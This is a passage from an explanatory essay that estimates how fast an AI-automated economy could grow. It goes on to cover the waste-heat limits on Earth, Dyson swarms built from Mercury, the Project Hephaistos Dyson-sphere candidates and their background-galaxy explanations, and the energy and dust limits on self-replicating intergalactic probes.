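- American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. At that rate they could produce the value of their own capital in about two years, and AI management might reduce this by a factor of two to four.
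- A humanoid robot earning a productive worker's wage would pay for its own construction in about five months. Allowing for the practical difficulties raises the estimate to one or two years, and cheaper design and management bring it back to about one.

The estimates agree, but both use prices from an economy where human workers are scarce. If robots became plentiful, the wage used in the second estimate would fall.

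Davidson and Hadshar expect the doubling time to shorten with experience. In related industries, output typically has to double one to five times before costs halve. If robots follow the same pattern, their growth rate would double about every one to five doublings of output.

In the third phase, very small machines copy themselves, if such nanotechnology is feasible. Davidson and Hadshar use animals to estimate how fast this could go. With plenty of food, fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. The two authors treat days or weeks as the fastest plausible doubling time. Another reader objected that evolution is unlikely to have found the fastest possible design, so engineers might beat it. That is fair, but the machines also have a harder task than the animals. A fruit fly eats complex molecules that other organisms have made, while a self-copying industry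 must start from rock, air and sunlight and also produce its own computers.

Actual robot production gives only a rough check on these figures. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, with production doubling every six months, and 570,000 robotic arms, with production doubling every eight years. The humanoid growth rate is weak evidence about self-reproduction, because such a small industry can buy its motors and chips from a far larger economy. Epoch AI also found that surges in demand, such as mobilisation for the Second World War, raised growth rates by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable industries, where people ran all of the factories.

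### Calculating how fast an economy could copy itself

The most detailed estimate comes from Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy. He uses a method that the mathematician John von Neumann devised for finding the fastest rate at which an economy can expand. It is easiest to follow for an economy with only one product. Suppose that each dollar of yearly output uses up *a* dollars of materials and requires *b* dollars of equipment, and that a fraction *d* of the equipment wears out each year. If producers reinvest everything, the growth rate is

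*g* = (1 − *a*)/*b* − *d*

and the doubling time is (ln 2)/*g*. With *a* = 0.4, *b* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.1, the growth rate is 0.65 a year and output doubles in 1.07 years.

The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* applies this reasoning to 398 American industries at once. Binder uses government data on what each industry buys from every other to find the mix of industries that can grow fastest together. The table gives his results for factories that run day and night, with normal stops for maintenance. Each row adds a complication to the one above it.

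| Assumption | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computers cost money | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Building and delivery take time | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| People consume roughly half the surplus | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

These results assume no new technology apart from the AI and robots that replace human labour. Binder prices a robot at $30,000, so one that worked around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. In his results, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computing raises the doubling time from 0.9 years to 1.5, though he says such a rise would not affect growth significantly.

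The present economy couldn't start growing at these rates, because it has the wrong mix of industries. Machinery makes up about 1 per cent of American output today but would make up 17 per cent in the fastest-growing mix. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two years to double again.

Different production methods cut the doubling time to between four and eight months. Robots need no offices, and when everything doubles within a year it makes little sense to build machines that last 30 years. Older methods also become attractive. A 1947 steel mill used many workers but little machinery, which suits an economy where labour is cheap and machines are scarce.

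At such speeds, delays matter more. If new equipment takes τ years to come into use, a growth rate that would otherwise be *r* falls to the value of *g* that satisfies

*g* = *r* × *e*^(−*g*τ)

A six-month delay cuts an economy's growth rate from 0.8 a year to 0.59. If engineers make its equipment ten times as productive, the rate rises only to 2.4, about four times as high.

The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* examines how much faster industry could grow with better technology, using energy as the test case. A power system can't grow faster than it can produce the energy needed to build its successor. Today's solar panels take about a year to do that, mainly because manufacturers build them to last for decades outdoors. Binder sketches a thin, short-lived design that would take about ten days, including storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines. After adding factories and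 delays, he puts the shortest doubling time at between ten days and a month. This bound applies only to the energy sector, and Binder accepts that the long supply chains for robots and chips could well be slower.

### Bottlenecks and choices

Chips may be the weakest point in the argument. A commenter on the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that chip-making is so complex, and its equipment takes so long to build, that it could hold back everything else. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital required, but conceded that he hadn't looked at the question in detail and that one of his broad categories could hide a bottleneck. This is a general weakness of the method, because the tables are in dollars and don't show when a whole industry depends on one kind of machine from one supplier.

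Many economists expect far less from AI. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu estimated that it would add about 1 per cent to American output over ten years. Binder objects that Acemoglu assumes AI will stay roughly as capable as it was in 2023. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether machines will be able to do nearly all work. Binder's tables contain no evidence on that, but they give a strong reason to expect unusually fast growth if work is fully automated.

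Another commenter asked who would buy a car every other day. Consumers wouldn't, so the fastest growth requires someone else who wants more factories, power or weapons. Binder thinks competition would give countries a reason to want them. If two equal countries could both grow at 0.8 a year, but one reinvested everything and the other only half, the first would have about twice the output of the second after two years. He also doubts that regulation could stop the process for good, since every country would have to refuse to take part. MacAskill and Moorhouse add in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that authoritarian states might gain the most, because they can force a higher savings rate and ignore environmental rules.

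These are reasons to expect a race if several rivals have the technology. They apply much less if one government or company controls it, or if the leading powers can verify an agreement to go slowly.

### How much heat the Earth can lose

Growth on Earth has a physical limit. People use about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and the planet absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, 6,000 times as much. Energy use would exceed the absorbed sunlight in fewer than 13 doublings.

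Heat would cause trouble well before then. Practically all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose it only by radiating it into space. The power a body radiates is proportional to the fourth power of its temperature. If *S* is the sunlight absorbed and *P* is the additional heat from human activity, the average surface temperature rises from *T*₀, now about 288 kelvins, to

*T* = *T*₀ × (1 + *P*/*S*)^(1/4)

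provided that the atmosphere traps heat as it does now.

| Energy use compared with today | Doublings from today | Warming from waste heat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 °C |
| 100 | 6.6 | 1.2 °C |
| 170 | 7.4 | 2 °C |
| 1,000 | 10 | 11 °C |
| 6,000 | 12.6 | 54 °C |
| 10,900 | 13.4 | 85 °C (oceans near boiling) |

The real climate would warm more, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and because melting ice exposes darker surfaces. Climate scientists' central estimate is that an additional 3.9 watts per square metre eventually warms the surface by about 3 °C. At that sensitivity, waste heat would cause 2 °C of warming once energy use reached about 65 times today's level. That takes about six doublings, so an industry that doubled every year would get there in six years.

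The figures in the table apply if the energy comes from fuel, such as hydrogen for fusion. Solar panels use light that already reaches the Earth, so they add heat only if they absorb light that the ground would have reflected. Over dark ocean they add almost none. Over bright desert, a panel might reflect 10 per cent of the light, while the sand would have reflected 35 per cent. The panel then absorbs an extra 25 per cent of the sunlight. If it also turns 25 per cent into electricity, each joule of electricity adds about one joule of heat, so solar power there warms the planet about as much as fusion would.

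Materials would also run short. Binder's solar design would exhaust known reserves of iodine and caesium at around 100 terawatts, about five times today's energy use, and tin at around 1,000 terawatts. Engineers could probably replace caesium and extract iodine from seawater. They have no comparable substitute for radiating waste heat into space, though they could reflect some sunlight away so that Earth absorbs less heat to begin with.

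### Testing the forecasts of overheating

Balbi and Lingam calculate in *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) that if energy use keeps growing by about 1 per cent a year, an Earth-like planet becomes uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years of the start of that growth. The formula above gives a similar answer, with the oceans near boiling after about 930 years.

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, reach a much earlier date. They write the time to any limit as *k*/*r*, where *r* is the yearly growth rate and *k* is the natural logarithm of the factor by which energy use must grow. For the limit at which the planet boils, they find that *k* is about 10. Energy use would reach that limit in about 1,000 years if it grew at 1 per cent a year, but in about 67 years at 15 per cent, the recent growth rate they give for AI's electricity use.

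The 67-year figure applies AI's growth rate to all the energy people use, starting now. Nachtrieb and Smith put AI at 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, but that is the share used by all data centres, and AI accounts for only part of it. Data centres used only about a quarter of 1 per cent of the world's energy. Growing at 15 per cent a year, they would take about 40 years to match today's total energy use, so the planet would boil after more than a century rather than after 67 years.

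The starting temperature in their formula also works out at about 255 kelvins, which is the Earth's temperature as seen from space, while the surface averages 288. Correcting this shortens the estimate by about five years. The choice of boiling as the limit matters far more, because farming would fail long before the oceans boiled.

Constant growth is the weakest assumption in both papers. World energy use grew by an average of 2.1 per cent a year between 1964 and 2024, and no large energy system has grown by 15 per cent a year for a century. Nachtrieb and Smith mention that higher electricity prices, more efficient chips and a shortage of training data could slow AI's growth. Rising temperatures would also give governments a reason to intervene. The calculations are best taken as proof that such growth must stop, not as forecasts of when the planet will become uninhabitable.

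Both papers also track energy use rather than output, though the two can grow at different rates. The world economy has grown by roughly 3.5 per cent a year since the 1960s, faster than its energy use, so each dollar of output now needs less energy. Computing could become much more energy-efficient, since today's chips are far from the Landauer limit. An industrial explosion has less room for such gains because it consists of making physical things. Binder notes that the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the theoretical minimum of energy. Halving their energy use would allow output to double once more on the same energy, equivalent to one more year of growth at his central rate.

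Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the oceans contain 1.6 × 10³¹ joules of fusion energy in the form of deuterium, a heavy kind of hydrogen. That would last more than 300 million years at 65 times today's rate of energy use, so fuel is not the obstacle to growth. To sustain energy use much above that rate, however, a civilisation would have to cool the Earth artificially or move its industry into space.

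## Collecting the whole output of the Sun

The Sun radiates 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, about 19 trillion times as much power as people use. Less than a billionth of the Sun's output reaches the Earth. An industry that had outgrown the planet could capture much of the rest by surrounding the Sun with solar collectors.

### Dyson's proposal

Scientific American's *Revisiting the Dyson Sphere* traces the idea to 1930s science fiction, but it is named after the physicist Freeman Dyson, who published a short paper on it in *Science* in 1960. Dyson wanted a new way to search for aliens. He argued that a civilisation whose energy use kept growing would eventually want all of its star's light, and that astronomers could detect the heat it gave off. To show that there was enough material, he calculated that Jupiter's mass, spread over a sphere at twice the Earth's distance from the Sun, would make a layer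 two to three metres thick. Taking Jupiter apart would need as much energy as the Sun gives off in 800 years.

A solid shell around the Sun, which the name "Dyson sphere" suggests, would not work. A shell that doesn't orbit has to hold itself up against the Sun's gravity, like a dome. In a steel shell at the Earth's distance, the stress would be about 3.5 × 10¹² pascals, whatever the shell's thickness. That is around 1,700 times what a very strong steel can bear, and even the diamond-like materials in Drexler's *Nanosystems* would be about 30 times too weak. A small push would also make the shell drift until it hit the Sun. The Sun's pulls on the different parts of a uniform shell cancel out even when the Sun is off-centre, so no force would bring the shell back.

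Dyson soon explained that he had meant a loose collection of objects in separate orbits, now called a Dyson swarm. Each collector falls freely around the Sun, so it needs very little strength. Builders can also add collectors one at a time and use the power from the first ones to make more.

### The Kardashev scale

In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilisations by the power they use. A Type I civilisation uses the energy available on its planet, a Type II civilisation uses the whole output of its star, and a Type III civilisation uses the output of its galaxy. The astronomer Carl Sagan later made the scale continuous with the formula

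*K* = (log₁₀ *P* − 6)/10

where *P* is power in watts. Each whole step is a factor of ten billion. Present energy use gives a *K* of 0.73, and the Sun's output gives 2.06.

Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that energy use would match the Sun's output after about 3,000 years of growth at 1 per cent a year, or about 200 years at 15 per cent. An industry that doubled every year, which is close to Binder's central estimate for a fully automated economy, would get there in 44 years. These calculations assume that collectors can be built as fast as demand grows.

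### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) give the best-known construction plan in *Eternity in six hours*, a study of whether people could power a fleet of probes to other galaxies. They chose Mercury for material because it is close to the Sun and rich in metal. Half of its mass, spread over a sphere the size of its orbit, would give 3.9 kilograms per square metre, equivalent to a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. The collectors would be lightweight mirrors that focus sunlight onto heat engines, perhaps combined with solar cells.

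Miners would launch rock from the surface, factories would turn it into collectors, and the collectors would beam power back to the miners. Armstrong and Sandberg make five assumptions:

- A third of the sunlight that falls on the collectors reaches Mercury as usable energy.
- The project begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on the surface.
- A tenth of the energy goes into launching material, and the rest goes into processing it or is lost.
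- Turning rock into working collectors takes five years.
- Half of Mercury's material is suitable.

The initial panels would produce about 3 gigawatts in full sunlight. A tenth of that power could launch 34 kilograms a second, since lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about 9 million joules. After five years the miners would have launched 5 million tonnes, enough for nearly 700 square kilometres of collectors. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that growth on this scale would use up Mercury in 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years.

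They say that the details don't matter much as long as the feedback works, and simple arithmetic supports this. The collecting area has to grow by a factor of about 4 × 10¹⁶, which would take 83 years if it grew only tenfold in each five-year cycle, and about 280 years if it only doubled.

Separating all of Mercury's material against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, which the Sun emits in about 80 minutes, so the total energy is not the main obstacle. If a third of the Sun's light reached Mercury as usable energy and a tenth of that went into launching material, a complete swarm could supply the energy in about 40 hours. But there is no swarm at the start, so early growth takes up most of the schedule. Near the end, the difficulty is handling the material. In the last four years, miners would have to move hundreds of millions of times as much material each year as people now extract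 on Earth, and the heat would have to be removed from the planet.

### The heat problem

The blog post *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* calculates how hot the planet would become. A surface of area *A* at temperature *T* can radiate at most

*P* = σ*AT*⁴

where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin⁴. If the Sun's full output turned into heat on Mercury, the surface would reach about 97,000 kelvins. Iron and rock melt at around 2,000 kelvins, and no known material stays solid much above 4,000. The post concludes that heat would limit the work after about two decades, and that the whole job would take decades to millennia longer than planned.

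The table shows how long dismantling Mercury would take if its surface stayed at a given temperature. Either half of the energy delivered to the planet lifts material, as the post assumes, or only a tenth does, as in the original design. In both cases, the rest is assumed to become heat on the surface.

| Surface temperature | Half the energy lifts material | A tenth lifts material |
|---|---|---|
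| 1,000 K | 13,000 years | 120,000 years |
| 2,000 K | 840 years | 7,600 years |
| 3,000 K | 170 years | 1,500 years |
| 4,000 K | 53 years | 470 years |

The objection rules out the 31-year timetable but not the swarm, which doesn't need all of Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg mention that the collectors could be iron film a thousandth of a millimetre thick, supported by struts. The film alone would weigh 8 grams per square metre, so miners would need only 0.2 per cent of the planet, even if half the material were wasted. At 2,000 kelvins, with a tenth of the energy used for lifting, they could launch that much in about 25 years. Struts and heat engines would add weight, and collectors ten times as heavy would take about 250 years to launch.

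The post also suggests mining asteroids, which get rid of heat more easily. The energy needed to take a body apart grows with the fifth power of its radius, while its surface area grows with the square. At the same temperature, a body a tenth as wide as Mercury could therefore be taken apart in a thousandth of the time. The asteroid belt contains 2.4 × 10²¹ kilograms, more than three times what the film would need.

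The post also suggests boiling Mercury away by aiming the Sun's light at it with mirrors. This fails because mirrors can't heat anything above the temperature of the Sun's surface, about 5,800 kelvins. An iron atom at that temperature moves at about 1.5 kilometres a second on average, roughly a third of Mercury's escape speed. Armstrong and Sandberg's design avoids this limit by converting the light into other forms of energy before sending it to the planet.

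### Orbits, copying and the Earth

Any two circular orbits of the same size around the Sun cross in two places. At Mercury's distance, collectors travel at 48 kilometres a second, and two whose orbits are tilted by 10 degrees to each other would collide at about 8 kilometres a second. Designers would have to stagger the orbits, and some collectors would then shade others. Armstrong and Sandberg reply that suitable orbit designs already exist, that each collector has plenty of energy for small corrections, and that the swarm doesn't have to catch all the light. Their reply is convincing for a swarm under control. If control failed for long, collisions would produce fragments that caused further collisions, so the swarm would need constant maintenance.

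Launching the material is a smaller problem. Mercury has almost no air, so electromagnetic launchers could throw it directly into space, using about 2.5 kilowatt-hours per kilogram.

Self-copying machinery is the least proven part of the plan. NASA produced a design for a self-replicating lunar factory in 1980, but no one has built a factory that can copy itself from raw rock. Armstrong and Sandberg rely on two broad assumptions, that people will eventually be able to do whatever nature does and that any task that can be performed can be automated. They expect self-replicating machines "over the next few millennia", so their 31-year timeline would begin only after someone had built them.

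That machinery would have to make nearly everything locally, including computer chips. If chips from Earth made up a millionth of the mass of the heavier collectors, factories on Earth would have to supply about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ kilograms of chips, more than a thousand times the mass of all the materials people extract in a year. Random breakdowns would be less dangerous than a design flaw, which every copy would share. If nine out of ten new collectors failed, the collecting area would still grow almost 70-fold in each cycle.

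A complete swarm at Mercury's distance would also block the Earth's sunlight. Leaving a gap for the Earth would barely reduce the power collected, but the Earth would then overheat. The swarm would give off the energy it used as infrared radiation, so the Earth would receive about as much heat from the swarm as it does from the Sun, on top of its normal sunlight. By the formula used earlier for waste heat, the average surface temperature would rise to about 70 °C. To prevent this, the builders would have to direct the swarm's heat away from the Earth or put a sunshade in front of it. These measures look feasible for anyone able to build a swarm, but the builders would have to want to protect the Earth.

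### Computers in orbit

By 2026 several companies had proposed putting solar-powered AI data centres in Earth orbit. SpaceX applied to the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to launch up to a million satellites for this purpose. Nachtrieb and Smith report that SpaceX gave the transition towards a Kardashev Type II civilisation as a main motivation in its application.

The commercial case depends on cheaper energy. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) explains that panels in a suitable orbit receive stronger and more constant sunlight than panels on the ground, and quotes Elon Musk's prediction that space will be the cheapest place for AI "within two years, maybe three". Philip Johnston, a founder of the start-up Starcloud, says in Sequoia Capital's *Greetings, Earthlings* that he first considered beaming solar power to Earth. He found that most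 of the energy would be lost on the way and that much of the rest would go to data centres anyway, so it made more sense to put the computers in orbit.

In Forethought's *will we put data centers in space*, Avi Parrack, the report's lead author, says the economics of space data centers depend on SpaceX's Starship rocket cutting launch costs to around $100 per kilogram or less. He thinks cooling may not be a major issue. A square metre of flat radiator at 300 kelvins gives off about 900 watts from its two sides, while a square metre of solar panel produces about 300 watts, so the radiators could be smaller than the panels.

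Readers have challenged the costs. One reader of Forethought's newsletter gave less than a 5 per cent chance that launches would become that cheap by 2032. In the forum discussion *will we really put data centers in space*, another reader objected to writing off the cost of orbital hardware over the same period as ground hardware.

Even if the plans succeed, the orbital data centres will be tiny compared with a swarm. A one-gigawatt data centre would use about 1/(4 × 10¹⁷) of the Sun's output, and a million satellites producing 100 kilowatts each would capture about 1/(4 × 10¹⁵). Rockets from Earth could not close this gap, because at $100 per kilogram, launching just the iron film would cost more than the world economy produces in 300 million years. Orbital data centres would give engineers experience with large solar arrays and radiators, but wouldn't test the mining and self-copying factories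 that a swarm depends on.

### Why a swarm must glow

Like the Earth, a swarm can lose its waste heat only by radiating it into space. If a full shell of radius *R* radiates the Sun's power *L* outward only, its temperature is

*T* = (*L*/4π*R*²σ)^(1/4)

At the Earth's distance the temperature is 394 kelvins, or about 120 °C, and the glow is brightest at an infrared wavelength of about 7 micrometres. At Mercury's distance the temperature is about 630 kelvins. Builders could place the computers further out to keep them colder and so lower the Landauer limit, but the total power radiated would stay the same.

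A star with a partial swarm should therefore look too dim in visible light and too bright in the infrared. If the swarm absorbs a fraction γ of the star's light, the star appears to have only 1 − γ of its normal brightness, and the rest comes out as heat. A civilisation could hide part of this signal by sending energy away as radio waves or storing it, though storage would eventually fill up.

### Project Hephaistos

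*Project Hephaistos* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed recent search. It began with about five million stars within 1,000 light years, using visible-light data from the Gaia satellite and infrared data from the 2MASS survey and the WISE space telescope. About 320,000 of these stars had usable WISE detections at both 12 and 22 micrometres, wavelengths where a swarm should stand out.

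The team compared each of these stars with 220,745 models of stars surrounded by partial swarms. These swarms absorbed at least a tenth of the star's light and had temperatures between 100 and 700 kelvins. About 11,000 stars matched a model closely. A neural network then removed stars in dusty clouds, and further checks removed stars with other natural explanations, weak signals or confused images. The seven remaining candidates were all M-dwarfs, the small, dim stars that are the most common kind in the galaxy.

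Suazo and colleagues wrote that brightness measurements alone could hardly prove that a Dyson sphere exists, and they did not claim to have found aliens. A disc of warm dust produces the same pattern in their model, although astronomers had never seen such bright discs around mature M-dwarfs. Another possibility was a distant galaxy almost directly behind the star, because WISE's images are too blurred to separate objects a few arcseconds apart (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree).

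Within months, Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2024), in *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates*, reported radio sources close to three of the seven candidates. Fewer than 1 per cent of M-dwarfs emit persistent, detectable radio waves, so they suspected that the sources were galaxies with black holes hidden by hot dust. Such galaxies are faint in visible light and bright in the infrared. They also argued that these galaxies were common enough to explain all seven candidates, but this relied on a density 3,600 times too high, because they gave the number per square arcminute as the number per square arcsecond. At the correct density, a search of five million stars would find, on average, less than one of the known galaxies of this kind within about 3 arcseconds of a star.

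Their suspicion was nevertheless right in the cases astronomers have examined most closely. Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2025), in *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere*, studied the source near candidate G with two networks of radio telescopes. They identified it as a galaxy with an active black hole, more than 5 arcseconds from the star, and detected no radio waves from the star. In the WISE images, the short-wavelength infrared light came from the position of the star, but the long-wavelength infrared light came from the position of the galaxy.

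The James Webb Space Telescope, which takes much sharper infrared images, observed candidates D and E in 2025. In *Project Hephaistos*, published in July 2026, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues traced each star's extra infrared light to a background galaxy about 1 arcsecond from the star. A swarm would have looked less than a hundredth of an arcsecond wide, far too small for Webb to separate from its star. Spectra confirmed that the extra light came from billions of light years away. At 15 micrometres, star D supplied only about 2 per cent of the combined light of the star and galaxy.

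Archive data on the other candidates also point to background objects, more strongly for some than for others (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, 2026, *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*).

| Candidate | Evidence of a background object | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| A | Radio source 4.9 arcseconds away | Suggestive |
| B | Radio source 0.4 arcseconds away | Strong |
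| C | Near-infrared source 3.6 arcseconds away | Strong |
| D | Galaxy in Webb images | Confirmed |
| E | Galaxy in Webb images | Confirmed |
| F | Slight signs in archive data | Marginal |
| G | Active galaxy in radio images | Confirmed |

The archive check also covered three newer candidates. Two showed marginal signs of contamination, and candidate I showed no obvious sign. That doesn't make candidate I promising, because the same check had found nothing suspicious about candidate D.

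Zackrisson and colleagues also explain why the 2024 search underestimated the number of false alarms from background galaxies. Suazo and colleagues had put the chance of a suitably bright galaxy within 3.25 arcseconds of a given star at 1.2 in 100,000. They applied this chance only to the roughly 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at long wavelengths, and so expected two or three false alarms. But some stars were in that group only because a galaxy behind them had supplied the light. Applying the same chance to all five million stars gives about 60 false alarms. That figure is too high, since other checks would have removed many of them. The true number depends on how many faint, dusty galaxies there are, which nobody has measured well.

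### What finding nothing implies

If the search could recognise every partial swarm, finding none among five million stars would imply, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than about one star in 1.7 million has one. The real limit is weaker because the search could miss swarms that absorb less than a tenth of their star's light or are colder than 100 kelvins, and its filters may have discarded real ones. A star behind a complete swarm might not appear in Gaia's visible-light catalogue. According to Suazo and colleagues, most earlier searches around individual stars looked for complete swarms, mainly in a satellite survey of about 250,000 infrared sources, and found no strong candidates. In 2022 the Hephaistos team also checked more than 100 million stars for partial swarms, but that study set only upper limits, the strictest being about one star in 100,000.

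A confirmed swarm would have proved that such structures are possible. Finding none is much weaker evidence that they are impossible, because the strength of that evidence depends on how common civilisations are. Suppose swarms are easy to build and every civilisation able to build one does. If one star in a billion has such a civilisation, the chance of finding no swarm among five million stars is 99.5 per cent, almost the same as if swarms were impossible. If one star in a million has one, the chance is only 0.7 per cent, and finding none would be strong evidence that something prevents swarms or that nobody wants them. Since nobody knows how common civilisations are, the case for or against a swarm around the Sun still depends mainly on the engineering.

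## Settling other galaxies

A civilisation with a working Dyson swarm would have far more energy than it needed to send spacecraft to other galaxies. In "Eternity in Six Hours", Armstrong and Sandberg proposed dismantling Mercury to build the swarm. Launching probes to hundreds of millions of galaxies would take six hours of the Sun's energy output in the most energy-intensive of their main designs.

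### Probes and launchers

The plan relies on self-replicating probes. One probe per galaxy is enough, because it can land on an asteroid, build a new swarm and send copies to the galaxy's other stars. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the replicator, the part that copies itself, weighs 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. They compare it to an acorn, which weighs about a gram and grows into a tree that makes more acorns. Their upper limit is Robert Freitas's 1980 design for a 500-tonne replicator that would need 500 years to copy itself.

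The 30-gram figure is very uncertain. An acorn grows in soil that other organisms helped make, while a replicator would have to extract everything from bare rock and make its own computer chips.

Fixed electromagnetic guns would launch the probes, which saves them from carrying fuel for the outward acceleration. A mass *m* moving at speed *v* has a kinetic energy of

*mc*² × (1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²) − 1)

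At half the speed of light, one kilogram has 1.4 × 10¹⁶ joules of kinetic energy, about as much energy as people now use in 12 minutes. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules every second, enough to accelerate 27 billion kilograms to that speed. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the collectors deliver a third of the Sun's output and that the launchers pass on half of that, which is enough to launch about 4.5 billion kilograms a second.

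Building the launcher is harder than supplying the energy. A probe accelerating at 10,000 times the Earth's gravity would need a track about 140 million kilometres long to reach half the speed of light, nearly the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Reaching 99 per cent of the speed of light would require a track longer than the distance from the Sun to Neptune. Armstrong and Sandberg mention lasers and particle beams, which could push probes without a track, but they don't work out a design.

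### Slowing down

The probe must carry its own means of stopping. If a rocket's exhaust leaves at a fraction *u* of the speed of light, the ratio of the probe's launch mass *M* to its final mass *m* is

*M*/*m* = ((1 + *v*/*c*)/(1 − *v*/*c*))^(1/(2*u*))

A nuclear fission rocket has an exhaust velocity, *u*, of about 0.04 times the speed of light. To stop from half the speed of light, its starting mass must be about 3^12.6, or a million, times its final mass, so a 30-gram replicator needs a 31-tonne probe. Stopping from 99 per cent of the speed of light would take a fission rocket heavier than Jupiter. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore assume more speculative rockets for higher speeds.

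| Braking rocket | Speed (share of light speed) | Probe mass | Reach (billion light years) | Galaxies within reach | Solar output needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 4.0 | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 7.6 | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kilograms | 13.3 | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

The last column measures energy and isn't a realistic schedule. With 500-tonne replicators, the same launches would use about 900 to 11,000 years of solar output, which is still far shorter than the journeys.

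Armstrong and Sandberg admit that the rockets' efficiency is one of their two weakest assumptions. They assume a fission rocket could use 90 per cent of the energy in its fuel. If it used half as much, the probe would have to weigh about 9,500 tonnes. Antimatter is further from present technology, since physicists have made less than a millionth of a gram of it. But a probe might brake against the target galaxy's magnetic field, which would save most of the fuel.

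### Dust

Their other weak assumption concerns dust. A probe travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light would hit a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram with the energy of a grenade, the most that Armstrong and Sandberg assume it could survive. The number of probes they must launch for one to arrive is

*R* = *e*^(*dA*ρ)

where *d* is the distance, *A* is the probe's cross-section and ρ is the number of dangerous grains per unit of volume. For the most distant galaxies they calculate an *R* of 31, and they allow for 40 launches per galaxy.

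Because the relation is exponential, ten times as much dust would raise *R* to about 7 × 10¹⁴. Galaxies a tenth as far away would still need only 31 probes each, and several million galaxies lie within that distance. Armstrong and Sandberg's formula therefore doesn't support their claim that even leaving our Local Group of galaxies would be problematic with that much dust.

The probe's shape is a more serious problem. The calculation assumes a cross-section of one square centimetre, but a 35-tonne probe that narrow would be about 18 kilometres long even if it were solid uranium. Increasing the cross-section to 100 square centimetres would shorten the probe to 180 metres, but it would then need roughly 150 launches per galaxy under the same assumptions about dust. Dust therefore makes the fission design much more demanding but doesn't rule it out, since shielding could reduce the number of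 launches.

### The reachable universe

The accelerating expansion of space, which limits how much a civilisation could ever compute, also limits how far it could travel. Even light can reach only some of the galaxies we see. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates the limit by adding up the distance that light covers in each period, reduced to today's scale:

distance = ∫ *c* d*t*/*a*(*t*)

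The integral runs from now into the infinite future, and *a*(*t*) is the scale of space relative to today. In the long run, *a* will double about every 12 billion years. If it already grew at that steady rate, the integral would be 12/ln 2, or 17.3 billion light years. With the actual expansion, it is 16.5 billion.

Ord calls the region inside this distance the affectable universe. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 per cent of those in the observable universe. A spacecraft that keeps up a fraction *f* of the speed of light can travel *f* times as far as light. At a tenth of the speed of light, it could therefore reach only a thousandth as many galaxies.

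The expansion of the universe gradually slows a coasting craft relative to the galaxies it passes. This is why Armstrong and Sandberg's fission probe reaches only 4 billion light years, while a craft that stayed at half the speed of light would reach 8.2 billion. Stopping along the way to accelerate again could therefore bring eight times as many galaxies within reach. The slowing also has an advantage, since a probe sent to a very distant galaxy would need to brake less when it arrived.

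Like Krauss and Starkman's bound on computation, these limits assume that dark energy has a constant density. *Everyone wants something better than ΛCDM* (2025) describes evidence from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, combined with other observations, that the density is changing, with a significance above 3 sigma. Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025), in *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, find that dark energy appears to be decaying, and one of their models favours a future in which the universe may eventually collapse. However, Macpherson and Valogiannis (2026), in *On the potential for inhomogeneities to mimic an evolving dark energy*, simulated a universe with constant dark energy, and one of their 20 simulated observers still measured a change like the reported one because matter was unevenly spread. If the acceleration stopped for good and expansion continued,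 the limit on reachable galaxies would disappear, whereas a collapse could cut the journeys short.

### The cost of waiting

About three galaxies pass out of reach every year. As a share of the total, this is tiny.

| Delay before setting out | Share of galaxies still within reach |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 99.98% |
| 10 million years | 99.8% |
| 100 million years | 98% |
| 1 billion years | 80% |
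| 10 billion years | 20% |
| 150 billion years | only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group |

Ord concludes that a civilisation could wait millions of years if the delay improved its spacecraft or its chance of survival. For example, making the probes 1 per cent faster would add about 3 per cent to the number of reachable galaxies, far more than would be lost by waiting ten million years.

Bostrom reached a similar conclusion in his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", which measures the loss in human lives. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own, contains 10¹³ stars. He also assumed that computers powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations a second and that running a human mind takes 10¹⁷. The supercluster could then support

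10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

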